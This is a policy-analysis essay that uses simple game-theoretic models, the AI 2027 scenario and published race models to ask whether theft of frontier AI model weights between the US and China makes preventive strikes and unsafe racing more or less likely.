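A simple model shows what this does to the benefit. Let *k* be the laggard's stock of chips as a fraction of the leader's, and assume that the speed-up from the stolen model is proportional to it. The laggard's research then runs at

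*pace* = 1 + 4*k*

times its normal speed. With equal chips the pace is 5. With a seventh as many it is only about 1.6.

Suppose the laggard starts six months of ordinary research behind, and the theft closes that gap. This overstates what the laggard gains, because the weights don't include the methods. The leader then works at five times normal speed for six months and does 30 months' worth of ordinary research. The last column of the table gives the leader's lead at the end of those six months, measured as the time the laggard would need to match what the leader has by then.

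| Laggard's situation | Pace | Ordinary research behind, after six months | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 1 | 30 months | 30 months |
| Theft, with a seventh of the leader's chips | 1.6 | 21 months | 13 months |
| Theft, with half of the leader's chips | 3 | 12 months | 4 months |
| Theft, with as many chips as the leader | 5 | None | None |

The theft helps the laggard in every case, but with a seventh of the chips it still ends up more than a year behind, further than it was before the leader had the model. Assuming that the speed-up is proportional to *k* may understate how much the laggard gains, since the first thousand copies of an AI researcher probably help more than the next thousand. If the speed-up grew with the square root of *k* instead, a laggard with a seventh of the chips would have a pace of 2.5 and trail by about six months, roughly where it started.

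National totals may also exaggerate China's disadvantage. American companies compete with one another for chips, while a Chinese government that felt threatened could give most of the country's chips to one project. *AI 2027* assumes this happens. By August 2027, China has 10% of the world's computing power and one company uses nearly all of it, while the leading American company has 20%. That two-to-one ratio corresponds to the third row of the table. If the American government pooled its companies' chips too, the ratio would rise back towards seven to one.

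Chinese laboratories have other ways to get computing power. Just Security reports that they have rented servers in other countries and carried training data to datacentres in Southeast Asia. It also reports that a senior American official believes DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled chips. The United States also relaxed its review of some chip exports to China in January 2026. But a government might hesitate to put a stolen American model on servers in another country, where it would be easier to discover.

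China's domestic industry won't close the gap soon. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce roughly 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia, its American competitor. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest AI datacentres has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the world's largest. It projects that the Chinese datacentre will stay far behind until at least 2028.

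### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is the best-known scenario of how this would play out. Writing it meant deciding what a stolen model would be worth, and that reasoning is useful even though a scenario can't tell us what would happen. Its starting point is also fairly close to the real world of late 2026. In the scenario, China has 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026 and is about six months behind OpenBrain, the fictional American leader.

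China's spies think they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its security. They have to choose between stealing the current model, Agent-1, and waiting for a better one that they may not be able to steal. Banerjee also suggests that a thief might have only one chance, but wouldn't be surprised if there were many, since security is hard.

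They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which triples the pace of OpenBrain's work on algorithms. OpenBrain says it hasn't released the model because it is dangerous, but the actual reason is that the company wants to focus on using it for its own AI research. The thieves use an insider's credentials to access about 25 servers and copy around 4% of the weights file from each. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours. An AI system monitoring OpenBrain's network detects the unusual traffic, and the company tells the White House, which can see that a state was responsible.

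The American government adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. The president authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent, the Chinese company that received the model. The attacks do little immediate damage because China has concentrated 40% of its computing power at a site with no connection to outside networks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

DeepCent spends the following months getting Agent-2 to run efficiently and training it further. By August it is still moving at only half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. Its AI systems multiply research speed by 10, compared with 25 for OpenBrain's. The scenario puts China two months behind. Because OpenBrain's multiplier rose from 10 in June to 25 in August, those two months are equivalent to between 20 and 50 months of ordinary research.

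The theft therefore keeps China in the race, but neither side feels safe. Chinese hawks want to act against Taiwan, where most American AI chips come from. The White House plans to seize the datacentres of slower American companies for OpenBrain if its lead is in danger, and asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese datacentres. These reactions are the authors' guesses, but they are still a problem for the view that theft calms a rivalry, because the theft in this story goes about as well as China could hope.

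AI 2027 has China steal only one model, although it treats a theft of the next model as very plausible and the choice between one theft and several as nearly a toss-up. It settles on one partly because OpenBrain and the American security services could make a second theft much harder, and slower to prepare, with few drawbacks. It also assumes that a country only two or three months behind would gain too little from another theft. The first reason seems stronger to me, given how much research can happen in two months.

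In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a related scenario from AI Futures Project, DeepCent also steals Agent-2, but this time it is more than six months behind. The scenario reuses the same companies and models, so it adds little independent support.

### When theft brings parity and when it brings little

Theft could bring the laggard close to parity if its spies took an unreleased model that already did much of the leader's research, soon after the leader began to use it. The laggard would also need to know enough about the training methods to build on the model, and its main project would need to have perhaps half as many chips as the leader's. Even then, parity might be brief. If the leader were doing research at five times normal speed, a stolen copy that would have stayed useful for six months in 2026 would be out of date in about five weeks. To stay level, the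 laggard would have to steal again or match the leader's pace itself.

Stealing a model that the leader already sells to the public would save a rival only months, because Chinese companies are only about three to ten months behind such models. Stealing a research model could also bring a modest gain if the rival had the skill to use it but could run far fewer copies than the leader.

A thief would gain almost nothing from stealing a model if a free one were nearly as good. A state with no serious AI project would also gain almost nothing. In *AI 2027*, Russian spies routinely steal American companies' algorithmic secrets, but Russia has no notable project to use them in.

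Chips therefore matter to the argument about war. The United States restricts chip sales to China, and the tighter those restrictions are, the less a stolen model helps China catch up. Even a laggard that was sure it could steal the decisive model would have good reason to fear the leader if it knew it could run only a seventh as many copies.

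## Why losing its margin could tempt the leader to strike

The argument for tolerating theft is mainly about the state that is behind. Theft also affects the state that is ahead, which has the stronger AI and may have the better means of attack. Those who favour hardening security against theft argue that theft could give the leader a motive to strike even if it removes the laggard's.

The leader is strongest before its rival catches up. If it expects to lose its margin, and fears what the rival would do next, it may decide to attack while it still has the advantage. If it waits a year, the rival might be using the leader's own model to defend its networks and design its weapons. This is the commitment problem again with the roles reversed. The rival is now the rising state, and it can't credibly promise to stop once it has caught up.

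### When the spread of a weapon leads to war

*Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) models two states, a leader that has a powerful new military technology and a laggard that may soon get it. In each round, they bargain over how to divide a prize worth 1, and the laggard has a chance *λ* of acquiring the technology through research or theft. Either state can go to war instead of accepting a division. The winner then takes the whole prize in every later round, but the destruction continues to harm both sides.

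Rearranged slightly, their result is that the leader attacks if

*wλ*(*a* − *b* − *H*) > 1 − *a* + *h*

where *a* is the leader's chance of winning a war while it alone has the technology, and *b* is its chance once both sides have it. The war costs the leader *h* per round and costs the two sides *H* together. The weight *w* is how much the leader cares about all future rounds compared with the present one. The right-hand side is what the leader gives up by fighting now, since the laggard could offer it the whole prize, worth 1, while a war is worth only *a* − *h*. The left-hand side is what the leader expects to lose later by keeping the peace. The laggard's costs count too, because a laggard that wants to avoid war will give the leader better terms.

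Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time now and 50% of the time after the laggard catches up, fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 per round, and *w* is 9. The right-hand side is then 0.2 and the left-hand side is 1.8*λ*, so the leader attacks only if the laggard has more than about an 11% chance per round of getting the technology.

The model's main prediction is that war becomes more likely as the expected shift in power becomes larger, more probable and longer-lasting. There is no war if the shift is smaller than the two sides' combined losses from fighting. If each side lost 0.25 per round by fighting in the example, the leader would never attack, even if it were certain to lose its monopoly. There is also no war once both sides have the technology, because the leader has no shift left to prevent. So in this model, the danger of war comes when the leader expects a theft that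 hasn't happened yet.

The Musket Wars in New Zealand are Bas and Coe's simplest example. In the early nineteenth century, the northern Maori tribes got muskets from European traders. They expected the southern tribes to get them soon, so they attacked while they still had the advantage. The fighting lasted almost 30 years and, by some estimates, reduced the Maori population by more than a quarter.

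The United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it alone had the atomic bomb. Bas and Coe explain this with a version of the model in which *λ* rises over time, and the leader's incentive to attack rises with it. A leader who thinks the danger is years away therefore puts off the costs of war. American intelligence thought that the Soviet Union would most likely test a bomb by 1953, with only a low chance of a test in 1951 or 1952. The test came in 1949, partly because Soviet spies had penetrated the American programme more deeply than analysts realised. Bas and Coe admit that they can't rule out other explanations, such as a lack of troops and bombs or moral objections to a surprise attack.

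An American government in the late 2020s, by contrast, would have little reason to think that *λ* was low, because it already knows that its companies probably couldn't keep out a top-tier state.

The model fits AI less well in other ways. Bas and Coe assume that neither state can affect the chance that the technology spreads. This is reasonable for European ships landing on a coast, but a leader in AI can buy better security, and should if that costs less than a war. They also assume there is only one new technology to acquire, although they report that the character of their results doesn't change if new ones keep arriving. In AI the next model always matters, so a theft wouldn't end the leader's fears for good. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise argue that the dangers of a race can recur at many stages.

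Bas and Coe also find that before either side has the technology, the state that expects to lose the race may attack, and is more likely to if it also expects a war later. A laggard that thinks the leader will one day use force to protect a monopoly therefore has an extra reason to strike now. This should worry critics of hardening, because tolerated theft could alarm a laggard that expected the leader to respond with force, though it could also calm the laggard by promising it a copy of the leader's model.

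### When the leader would strike

The strike condition for the leader has the same form as the one for the laggard. Count being dominated by the laggard as a loss of 1. Let *e* be the chance that the laggard overtakes the leader and dominates it, *s* the chance that a strike would prevent this, and *c* the expected cost of striking. The leader strikes if

*s* × *e* > *c*

Suppose, again for illustration, that *s* is 0.6, higher than the laggard's 0.5 because the leader has better tools, and that *c* is 0.15. The leader then strikes only if *e* is above 0.25.

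| Leader's situation | *s* | *e* | *c* | *s* × *e* | Does it strike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects no theft | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.03 | No |
| Expects theft | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Expects theft; laggard has few chips | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.09 | No |
| Expects theft; nuclear retaliation is plausible | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.21 | No |

Combining this with the earlier example for the laggard shows that only a narrow range of theft levels may keep both sides from striking. The laggard held back only if its chance of a timely theft, *q*, was above one half. Suppose that *e* rises steadily from 0.05 when theft is impossible to 0.35 when it is certain, so *e* = 0.05 + 0.3*q*. The leader then holds back only if *q* is below two thirds. Neither side strikes if *q* is between one half and two thirds, and outside that range one of them does.

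That calculation assumes the two governments agree on *q*, but the laggard knows how good its spies are and the leader has to guess. If the laggard puts its chance of success at 40% and the leader puts it at 70%, both have reason to strike. If the laggard is privately 90% sure and the leader thinks the chance is only 30%, neither has. So peace is most secure when the laggard's spies are excellent and the leader doesn't know it, but no government could adopt that as a policy.

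A leader may also want to dominate the laggard, and theft makes that less likely. Suppose it values dominating at 0.3, on the scale where being dominated is a loss of 1. In the earlier example, theft cut the leader's chance of dominating from 60% to 30%, so it loses 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If *e* is 0.2, fear of being dominated gives only 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, which isn't enough for a strike. Adding the 0.09 to *e* gives 0.6 × 0.29 = 0.17, and the leader strikes. Theft is therefore more likely to provoke a leader that wants to dominate than one that only wants to avoid being dominated.

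### Preserving a monopoly and preventing one

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply the same kind of reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. They consider three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low. But they think war is more likely to come from a state trying to preserve its monopoly on AGI than from a state trying to prevent such a monopoly.

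That comparison favours hardening. A leader afraid of losing its margin would fight to preserve a monopoly, while a laggard afraid of being left behind would fight to prevent one. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the laggard's war, which critics of hardening worry about, is the less likely of the two. However, their finding concerns a leader that has AGI when its rivals don't. In late 2026, anyone can download a Chinese model only months behind the best American ones, so no state has a comparable monopoly to defend. The leader would probably be seriously tempted to strike only later, if automated AI research opened a much wider gap.

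Import AI, an AI research newsletter, quotes the framework from RAND's published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The framework's four variables are the expected shift in the balance of power, the effectiveness of different preventive strategies, the costs of those strategies, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. An attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops AGI first.

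Theft makes the expected shift in power faster, because the laggard could catch up in days instead of months. It may also make the advantage of being first less durable. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that some analysts think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. A leader that expected thieves to copy each new model would have less to gain from fighting to keep its lead, since a successful strike would protect that lead only until the next theft.

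Theft also makes a strike less effective, because bombing a datacentre doesn't delete copies of the weights stored elsewhere. The leader would have to destroy the chips the laggard uses to run and improve the model, and keep the laggard from replacing them. Chips are large, expensive and slow to make, so an attack could still delay the laggard, but it couldn't undo the theft.

The fourth variable is whether conflict seems inevitable, and tolerating theft might unintentionally make it seem more so. A leader that discovers a theft learns that its rival was willing to take its most valuable technology, and may conclude that the rival means to use it. The discovery would be less of a shock if the leader had quietly expected theft for years. But a new president who hadn't agreed to tolerate theft might not feel bound by a predecessor's decision to do so.

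### What the leader would try before attacking

A leader would compare an attack with every other way of protecting its margin, not just with doing nothing. In the example where theft lifts *e* to 0.35, an attack is worth 0.21 − 0.15 = 0.06 to the leader. Suppose that better security would bring *e* down to 0.15 and cost 0.05. The security would be worth 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15, more than the attack. Afterwards the leader would have no reason to attack, because an attack would gain it only 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09, less than the attack's cost of 0.15.

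Even after a theft, the leader can secure its next model instead of attacking, because the stolen copy will go out of date and the laggard will soon need the newer one. But security measures that take years would come too late if the laggard could overtake the leader in months.

Tighter limits on the laggard's chips would also lower *e*. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes how successive American administrations have used export controls and investment restrictions to keep critical inputs from strategic competitors. New restrictions wouldn't remove the chips the laggard already has, so they too would replace an attack only if the leader had time to wait. Both measures would also bring back some of the laggard's fear of being left behind.

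Covert sabotage acts faster. Suppose that a cyberattack on the laggard's project is half as likely to work as an open attack and costs a fifth as much, so that *s* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.03. It would be worth 0.105 − 0.03 = 0.075, slightly more than the 0.06 from an open attack, so the leader would prefer sabotage even though an open attack also passes the test. The leader would have the same motive for sabotage as a laggard if a laggard with a stolen model seemed about to pull ahead, though people usually imagine the laggard as the saboteur in the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues expect. In *AI 2027*, the leader reacts to the theft of its model with sabotage.

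Sabotage might fail, though. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme. A leader whose sabotage failed would have the same problem as before, but with a more alert opponent and fewer options.

Threats to punish theft work best before the theft happens. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit to specific responses to the theft of model weights, such as economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences. A detailed, mostly classified policy would guide officials, and a shorter, vaguer public statement would shape what adversaries expect. If the laggard believed the threat, it might not steal at all, which would bring back the fears that theft was supposed to calm. Once the laggard had the weights, a threat could discourage it from stealing again but couldn't make it delete every copy, because the leader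 couldn't verify the deletion.

The leader could also prepare to live with a stronger rival. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should make its AI sector more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the technology takes. The strategy isn't meant to win the race or slow it. Applied to this case, resilience would make it harder for a laggard that has overtaken the leader to dominate it. A leader that could survive being second would have much less reason to attack, and resilience wouldn't take anything away from the laggard.

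An attack therefore becomes likely only when the leader has run out of better choices. It would have to believe that the laggard was about to overtake it, that security and chip controls would act too slowly, that sabotage had failed or would fail, and that it couldn't safely live with a stronger rival. All of these could be true at once during a very fast period of automated AI research, but that seems unlikely at the pace of 2026.

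### Reasons for the leader to hold back

China's nuclear weapons are the most obvious reason not to attack it. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something seemingly harmless, and running a stolen model looks like any other use of a datacentre. Policymakers would also have to take superintelligence seriously to start such a war, and many may dismiss it as science fiction.

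The leader has nuclear weapons too, which protect it if the laggard overtakes it. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) debate this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays. Fearon, whose theory of war explains the laggard's fears, argues there that AGI won't make a reliable disarming strike or a perfect missile defence possible. The task is too complex, nobody can test the plan in real conditions, and the defender can use decoys. If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons both raise *c* and lower *e*, and the leader has little reason to fear being dominated, whatever the laggard steals.

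But if nuclear deterrence will survive AGI, then *d*, the laggard's chance of being dominated, is also small, and the laggard had little reason to attack in the first place. The dispute over theft matters mainly if governments doubt that deterrence will survive. Mueller argues in the same collection that fear of a disarming strike could motivate a preventive attack even if such a strike were a fantasy. Rendall and colleagues similarly concede that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a state might take that risk again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself at great speed.

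The leader's edge in chips is a better reason for calm. With a seventh of the leader's computing power, a laggard that stole a research model would probably still fall further behind, so *e* would hardly move. But a theft that helped the laggard so little wouldn't do much to calm it either, which is a problem for critics of hardening. If the theft transformed the laggard's prospects, the leader would have to take it seriously.

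Even so, the two effects needn't be the same size. Drawing level frees the laggard from most of what it feared, without yet putting the leader in danger of being dominated. For that, the laggard would have to pull far ahead, which would take more than a stolen copy. It would need more chips, better researchers or a greater willingness to take risks. Someone who favors tolerating theft can therefore argue that *d* falls a long way before *e* rises much. I think this is the best answer to the fear of a declining leader. It works less well if the leader wants dominance for itself, because it then loses something as soon as the laggard catches up.

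A leader that doesn't know about a theft has no new reason to attack. In Bas and Coe's model, a leader that could watch the laggard's progress perfectly would wait and strike at the last moment, when it would otherwise be certain to lose its monopoly. A leader that could see nothing would never reach a point at which waiting was clearly a mistake, so the laggard might succeed before the leader acted. The laggard therefore has a reason to keep its theft secret. The leader might still find out, for example when the laggard's models suddenly improved. It would then learn of the theft and of its lost lead at the same time, with little opportunity to try the slower remedies.

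### Suspicion without proof

A leader is more likely to suspect a theft than to be certain or unaware of one. It might see unusual traffic on a company's network, or a rival's model that is better than it should be. Let *t* be the chance, in the leader's view, that the laggard has stolen the leader's best model. Suppose as before that *e* is 0.05 without the theft and 0.35 with it. Then *e* = 0.05 + 0.3*t*, and the leader would attack if it were more than two-thirds sure of the theft.

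An open attack on mere suspicion would probably hurt the leader more, because allies would object and the victim would have a better claim to retaliate. If this raised *c* from 0.15 to 0.2, the leader would have to be about 94% sure the theft had happened before attacking openly was worthwhile. With the earlier figures of 0.3 and 0.03, sabotage would be worthwhile if the leader thought the chance of theft was more than one in six. Suspicion could therefore easily be enough for a covert attack, even though it is a poor reason for an open war.

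That attack might fall on an innocent state. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that cannot see a rival's nuclear programme clearly and waits to attack until success seems imminent. In the model, the rival sometimes succeeds by surprise, suspected progress causes crises, and the state may start a "mistaken" preventive war. Such mistakes may be easier to make with AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that planes and missiles are easy to count, whereas estimates of an AI system's abilities are imprecise and often wrong. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that just believing a rival is months from a breakthrough could be destabilising, because states would act on rumours.

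Uncertainty can also make a government more careful. A RAND analysis summarised in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also discourage governments from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or how close the danger is. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the leading state thinks it can safely wait for better information.

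The laggard can do little to reassure the leader. Bas and Coe (2012) note that a state trying to catch up will always say that its progress is slow, so its rival ignores any statement it can't check. The leader would ignore a denial of theft for the same reason. Inspections might help an innocent laggard, but one that had stolen the model would have to refuse them or reveal the theft, and an innocent one might also refuse, to protect its own secrets. If the leader's security is known to be weak, the leader will still suspect theft when a laggard catches up entirely through its own work.

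## How theft changes the speed and caution of the race

Both governments also have to decide how fast to build AI and how much safety work to skip. A hurried race leaves less time for diplomacy and makes each side more afraid of falling behind, so if theft changes the pace, it also changes the chance of a strike. Some people say that theft slows the race, because winning is worth less if the other side can steal the model. Others say that theft speeds up the race, because it brings the two sides closer together.

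### A prize that thieves can take

A state that won the race and kept its weights secure would be the only one with the most powerful AI. If the loser could steal the winning model, that monopoly wouldn't last, so winning would be worth less and losing would hurt less. A government has little reason to rush towards a breakthrough that its rivals will have almost immediately, so better security could encourage racing. Some people make the same point about "moats", the business term for whatever keeps competitors from copying a successful firm.

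Suppose that winning is worth 1 to a state, losing is worth −1 and ending up level is worth 0. The stake, or the difference between winning and losing, is 2. If the loser has an even chance of stealing the winner's model and drawing level, winning is worth 0.5 and losing −0.5, so the stake halves to 1. This assumes that each side can steal from the other. If only China can steal, winning is worth 0.5 to the United States, but losing is still worth −1. The stake is then 1.5 for each country, and the incentive to race falls by a quarter instead of a half.

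*Against racing to AGI* gives theft as one reason not to race. A state can't rely on winning a decisive advantage if competitors can steal its weights and are skilled enough to improve on them. In the paper's initial payoffs, each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. A state that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0, so each state does better by racing whatever the other does. The dangers of a race then lower the 2 to 1, and doubts about a decisive advantage lower the 4 to 3. With these changes, a state that expects its rival to hold back gains nothing by racing. Only the order of the payoffs matters, but the 0 for the state left behind seems too low if that state can steal weights. If theft raised it above 1, holding back would be better even against a rival that raced.

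In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the possible catastrophe is. An essay from the Lowy Institute explains that states accept the risk of extinction because everyone shares it, while only the winner gets supremacy. This suggests that a state would have less reason to accept the risk if it couldn't keep that supremacy to itself. Both works use "preemption" to mean deploying an unfinished system before the rival does, not attacking the rival.

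Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a similar idea. In the model, three laboratories each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Going faster improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all of them. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

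| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A head start matters half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| A head start doesn't matter | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets the pace for everyone | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The figures for the ordinary race are a scenario's assumptions, so only the comparison between the rows is informative. Gan shows that laboratories would slow to the pace in the last row if each published its findings at once, because nobody could get ahead and each would bear the full risk that its research added. Theft is a poor substitute for publication because it comes late, works in one direction and may fail. Its effect might resemble the second row, where a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by about 1.6 instead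 of 2.5.

In the same model, adding a third laboratory speeds up the race, which counts against the critics of hardening. Two competing laboratories spend 11% of their computing power on capability research and take about 28 months, while three spend 50% and take 18. A theft that turned a distant follower into a serious contender would be a little like adding the third laboratory.

The companies that build the models are a bigger problem for the moat argument. They develop models largely to sell access, and a foreign spy agency with a secret copy takes few of their customers. The possibility of theft therefore gives them little reason to slow down. Governments may not respond much either. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, yet finds that American policy is still based on the belief that moving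 fast secures a lasting lead. Nobody knows how much faster the race would have gone if leads had been secure, but short leads clearly haven't stopped it. Theft can discourage racing only if the people in charge expect it and think it will deprive them of the lead they are racing for.

### How much time the leader loses

People who think theft speeds up the race are usually imagining the later stage of automated AI research. In one example from online debates about weight security, the leader has a model that automates 90% of AI research. At full speed, the leader needs about four months to build a much better model and another four to build a superintelligent one. The laggard has a fifth of the computing power, so each step would take it about 20 months.

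Neither side is sure of these numbers. The leader thinks each of its own steps will take two to eight months, and each of the laggard's will take five to 80 months. If the laggard can't steal the current model, it needs another 12 to 24 months to build an equivalent before it can begin the two steps.

In the example, the leader has at least 10 months before the laggard could reach superintelligence if the weights are stolen, and at least 22 months if they are secure. The original version gives five and 17 months because it counts only one of the two steps the laggard has to take, each of which takes at least five months. The table adds the two steps together, assuming both are fast, both typical or both slow.

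| Pace of each side's steps | Leader at full speed | Laggard with stolen weights | Laggard without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 months | 10 months | 22 months |
| Typical | 8 months | 40 months | 58 months |
| Slow | 16 months | 160 months | 184 months |

The conclusion still holds after the correction, though in a weaker form. Suppose the leader wants to use half its computing power for safety, and this doubles its typical time to finish from eight months to 16. With secure weights, it would still finish before even a fast laggard, which needs 22 months. After a theft, a fast laggard could finish in 10 months, so a leader this careful would risk losing. Theft also takes away 12 months in which the two governments could have negotiated or worked out how to check each other's promises.

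However, the danger depends on comparing a typical leader with an unusually fast laggard. If AI research turns out to be easier than expected, it will probably be easier for both. In the fast row, the leader finishes in four months and the laggard in ten, even after the theft. In the typical row, the leader could take four times as long as it needs and still win. The laggard overtakes a careful leader only if it has an advantage of its own, such as better methods or hidden chips. A leader that worried about such an advantage would hurry, but one that knew how few chips the laggard had might not.

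The leader also has to use the extra time well. A leader with a 22-month margin could spend it on safety and diplomacy, or on secretly preparing to dominate everyone else.

### The standard model of a careless race

Much of the later work on AI races builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

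A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *E* if another team succeeds, where *E* is the enmity between teams. If *E* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *E* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the levels of safety at which no team could do better by changing its choice alone. When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*nE*). When each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses *x*/(*nE* − *E* + 1). When all capabilities are public, the most capable team wins, and its safety level is

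*safety* = *G*/*E*

where *G* is its lead in capability over the runner-up. In each case, a result above 1 means full safety. The leading team cuts safety just far enough that the runner-up would rather lose than take the risks needed to overtake it.

The risk of disaster for two teams with maximum enmity (*E* = 1) is as follows. A higher *μ* means that skill matters more relative to risk-taking.

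| What the teams know | Risk if *μ* = 1 | Risk if *μ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

In this table, more information never makes the race safer and often makes it more dangerous. A leader that knows its rival is close behind takes fewer precautions, whereas one that knows nothing chooses a level of safety suited to an average race. In other cases, public information can be safer than private information, if enmity and *μ* are both low. Less enmity always reduces the risk, and more teams usually increase it.

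Theft shrinks the leader's lead, *G*, and in the model a smaller lead can make the leader less careful. If enmity is 0.8 and the lead is 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75. If theft cuts the lead to 0.2, safety falls to 0.25 and the risk of disaster rises from 25% to 75%.

But the formula also includes the argument about stealable prizes, because enmity, the difference between winning and watching a rival win, falls if the loser can steal the winning model. The leader's caution depends on the ratio of its lead to enmity, so neither claim is right in every case. Theft makes the leader less careful only if it reduces the lead by a larger proportion than it reduces enmity. If both fell by two thirds, the leader would be exactly as careful as before.

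Theft fits the rest of the model less well. In the model, the teams' capabilities are independent, but a thief's capability comes partly from its victim. Each team chooses its level of safety once and can't respond to what the others do. A leader can't improve its security, and no team can attack another. A thief also learns about the leader while the leader may learn nothing, and the model doesn't include that case.

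Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, relaxed the assumption that even a tiny lead guarantees victory by letting chance affect who wins. They find that teams compete less when they discover they are far apart, but race to the bottom on safety when they discover they are close. Public information is more dangerous than private information only if small leads are very likely to decide the race, and it is often safer if luck plays a larger part.

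Theft could make rivals calmer by letting them see each other's models. Suppose two states are equally matched, but each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is far ahead. Each may speed up in case this is true, and each will see the other speeding up. Accurate information could stop this spiral. But theft also narrows any gap it reveals, so the leader can no longer feel safe behind a wide lead.

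Emery and colleagues also let the loser's carelessness contribute to the disaster, not just the winner's. In general, the more the loser's carelessness contributes, the riskier the race becomes, partly because losers tend to be weaker teams that take fewer precautions. This makes theft more worrying, since a state that runs a stolen model with poor safeguards could cause a disaster without taking the lead.

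In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. If governments behaved this way, theft might make the trailing state more careful by letting it catch up, while making the leading state less careful. But a game with volunteers is weak evidence about governments.

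### When being level allows both sides to stop

Close competition looks less dangerous if the competitors can watch each other and change their pace. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. In their model, disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research.

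They describe a pattern they call pacing. A firm that is behind always races. The leader advances to a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then waits until either safety research or its rival catches up. If the firms are level and not too far beyond what is safe, both pause. Pacing can last if the risk of disaster is high enough. If the risk is low, both firms race, and at intermediate levels of risk either pattern is possible.

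This is nearly the reverse of the earlier result, because being level lets both firms stop. Theft could help by bringing the laggard level sooner. But the firms in this model earn profits continuously and neither can win a decisive advantage, so they lose much less by pausing than a state that feared for its survival might. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. They also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, since a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

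Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, also consider firms that can only stop permanently. They find that if each firm would learn too slowly that its rival had stopped, both may race until disaster strikes, because stopping first achieves nothing. If each firm thinks its rival is very likely to be a fanatic that will never stop, they always race to disaster. Spies with lasting access to the leader's systems could notice a stop quickly, but a stolen weight file can't show one because it is only a snapshot.

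### A leader whose research leaks

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, comes closest to modelling a race with espionage. It covers two countries, and the one behind advances partly through its own research and partly through knowledge that leaks from the leader:

*follower's speed* = *own research* + 0.106 × *gap*

Each month, leakage closes about a tenth of the capability gap between the leader and the follower. In the main example, the follower is six months behind and at first gets about four fifths of its progress from leaks. If the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, because it has less left to copy as the gap narrows.

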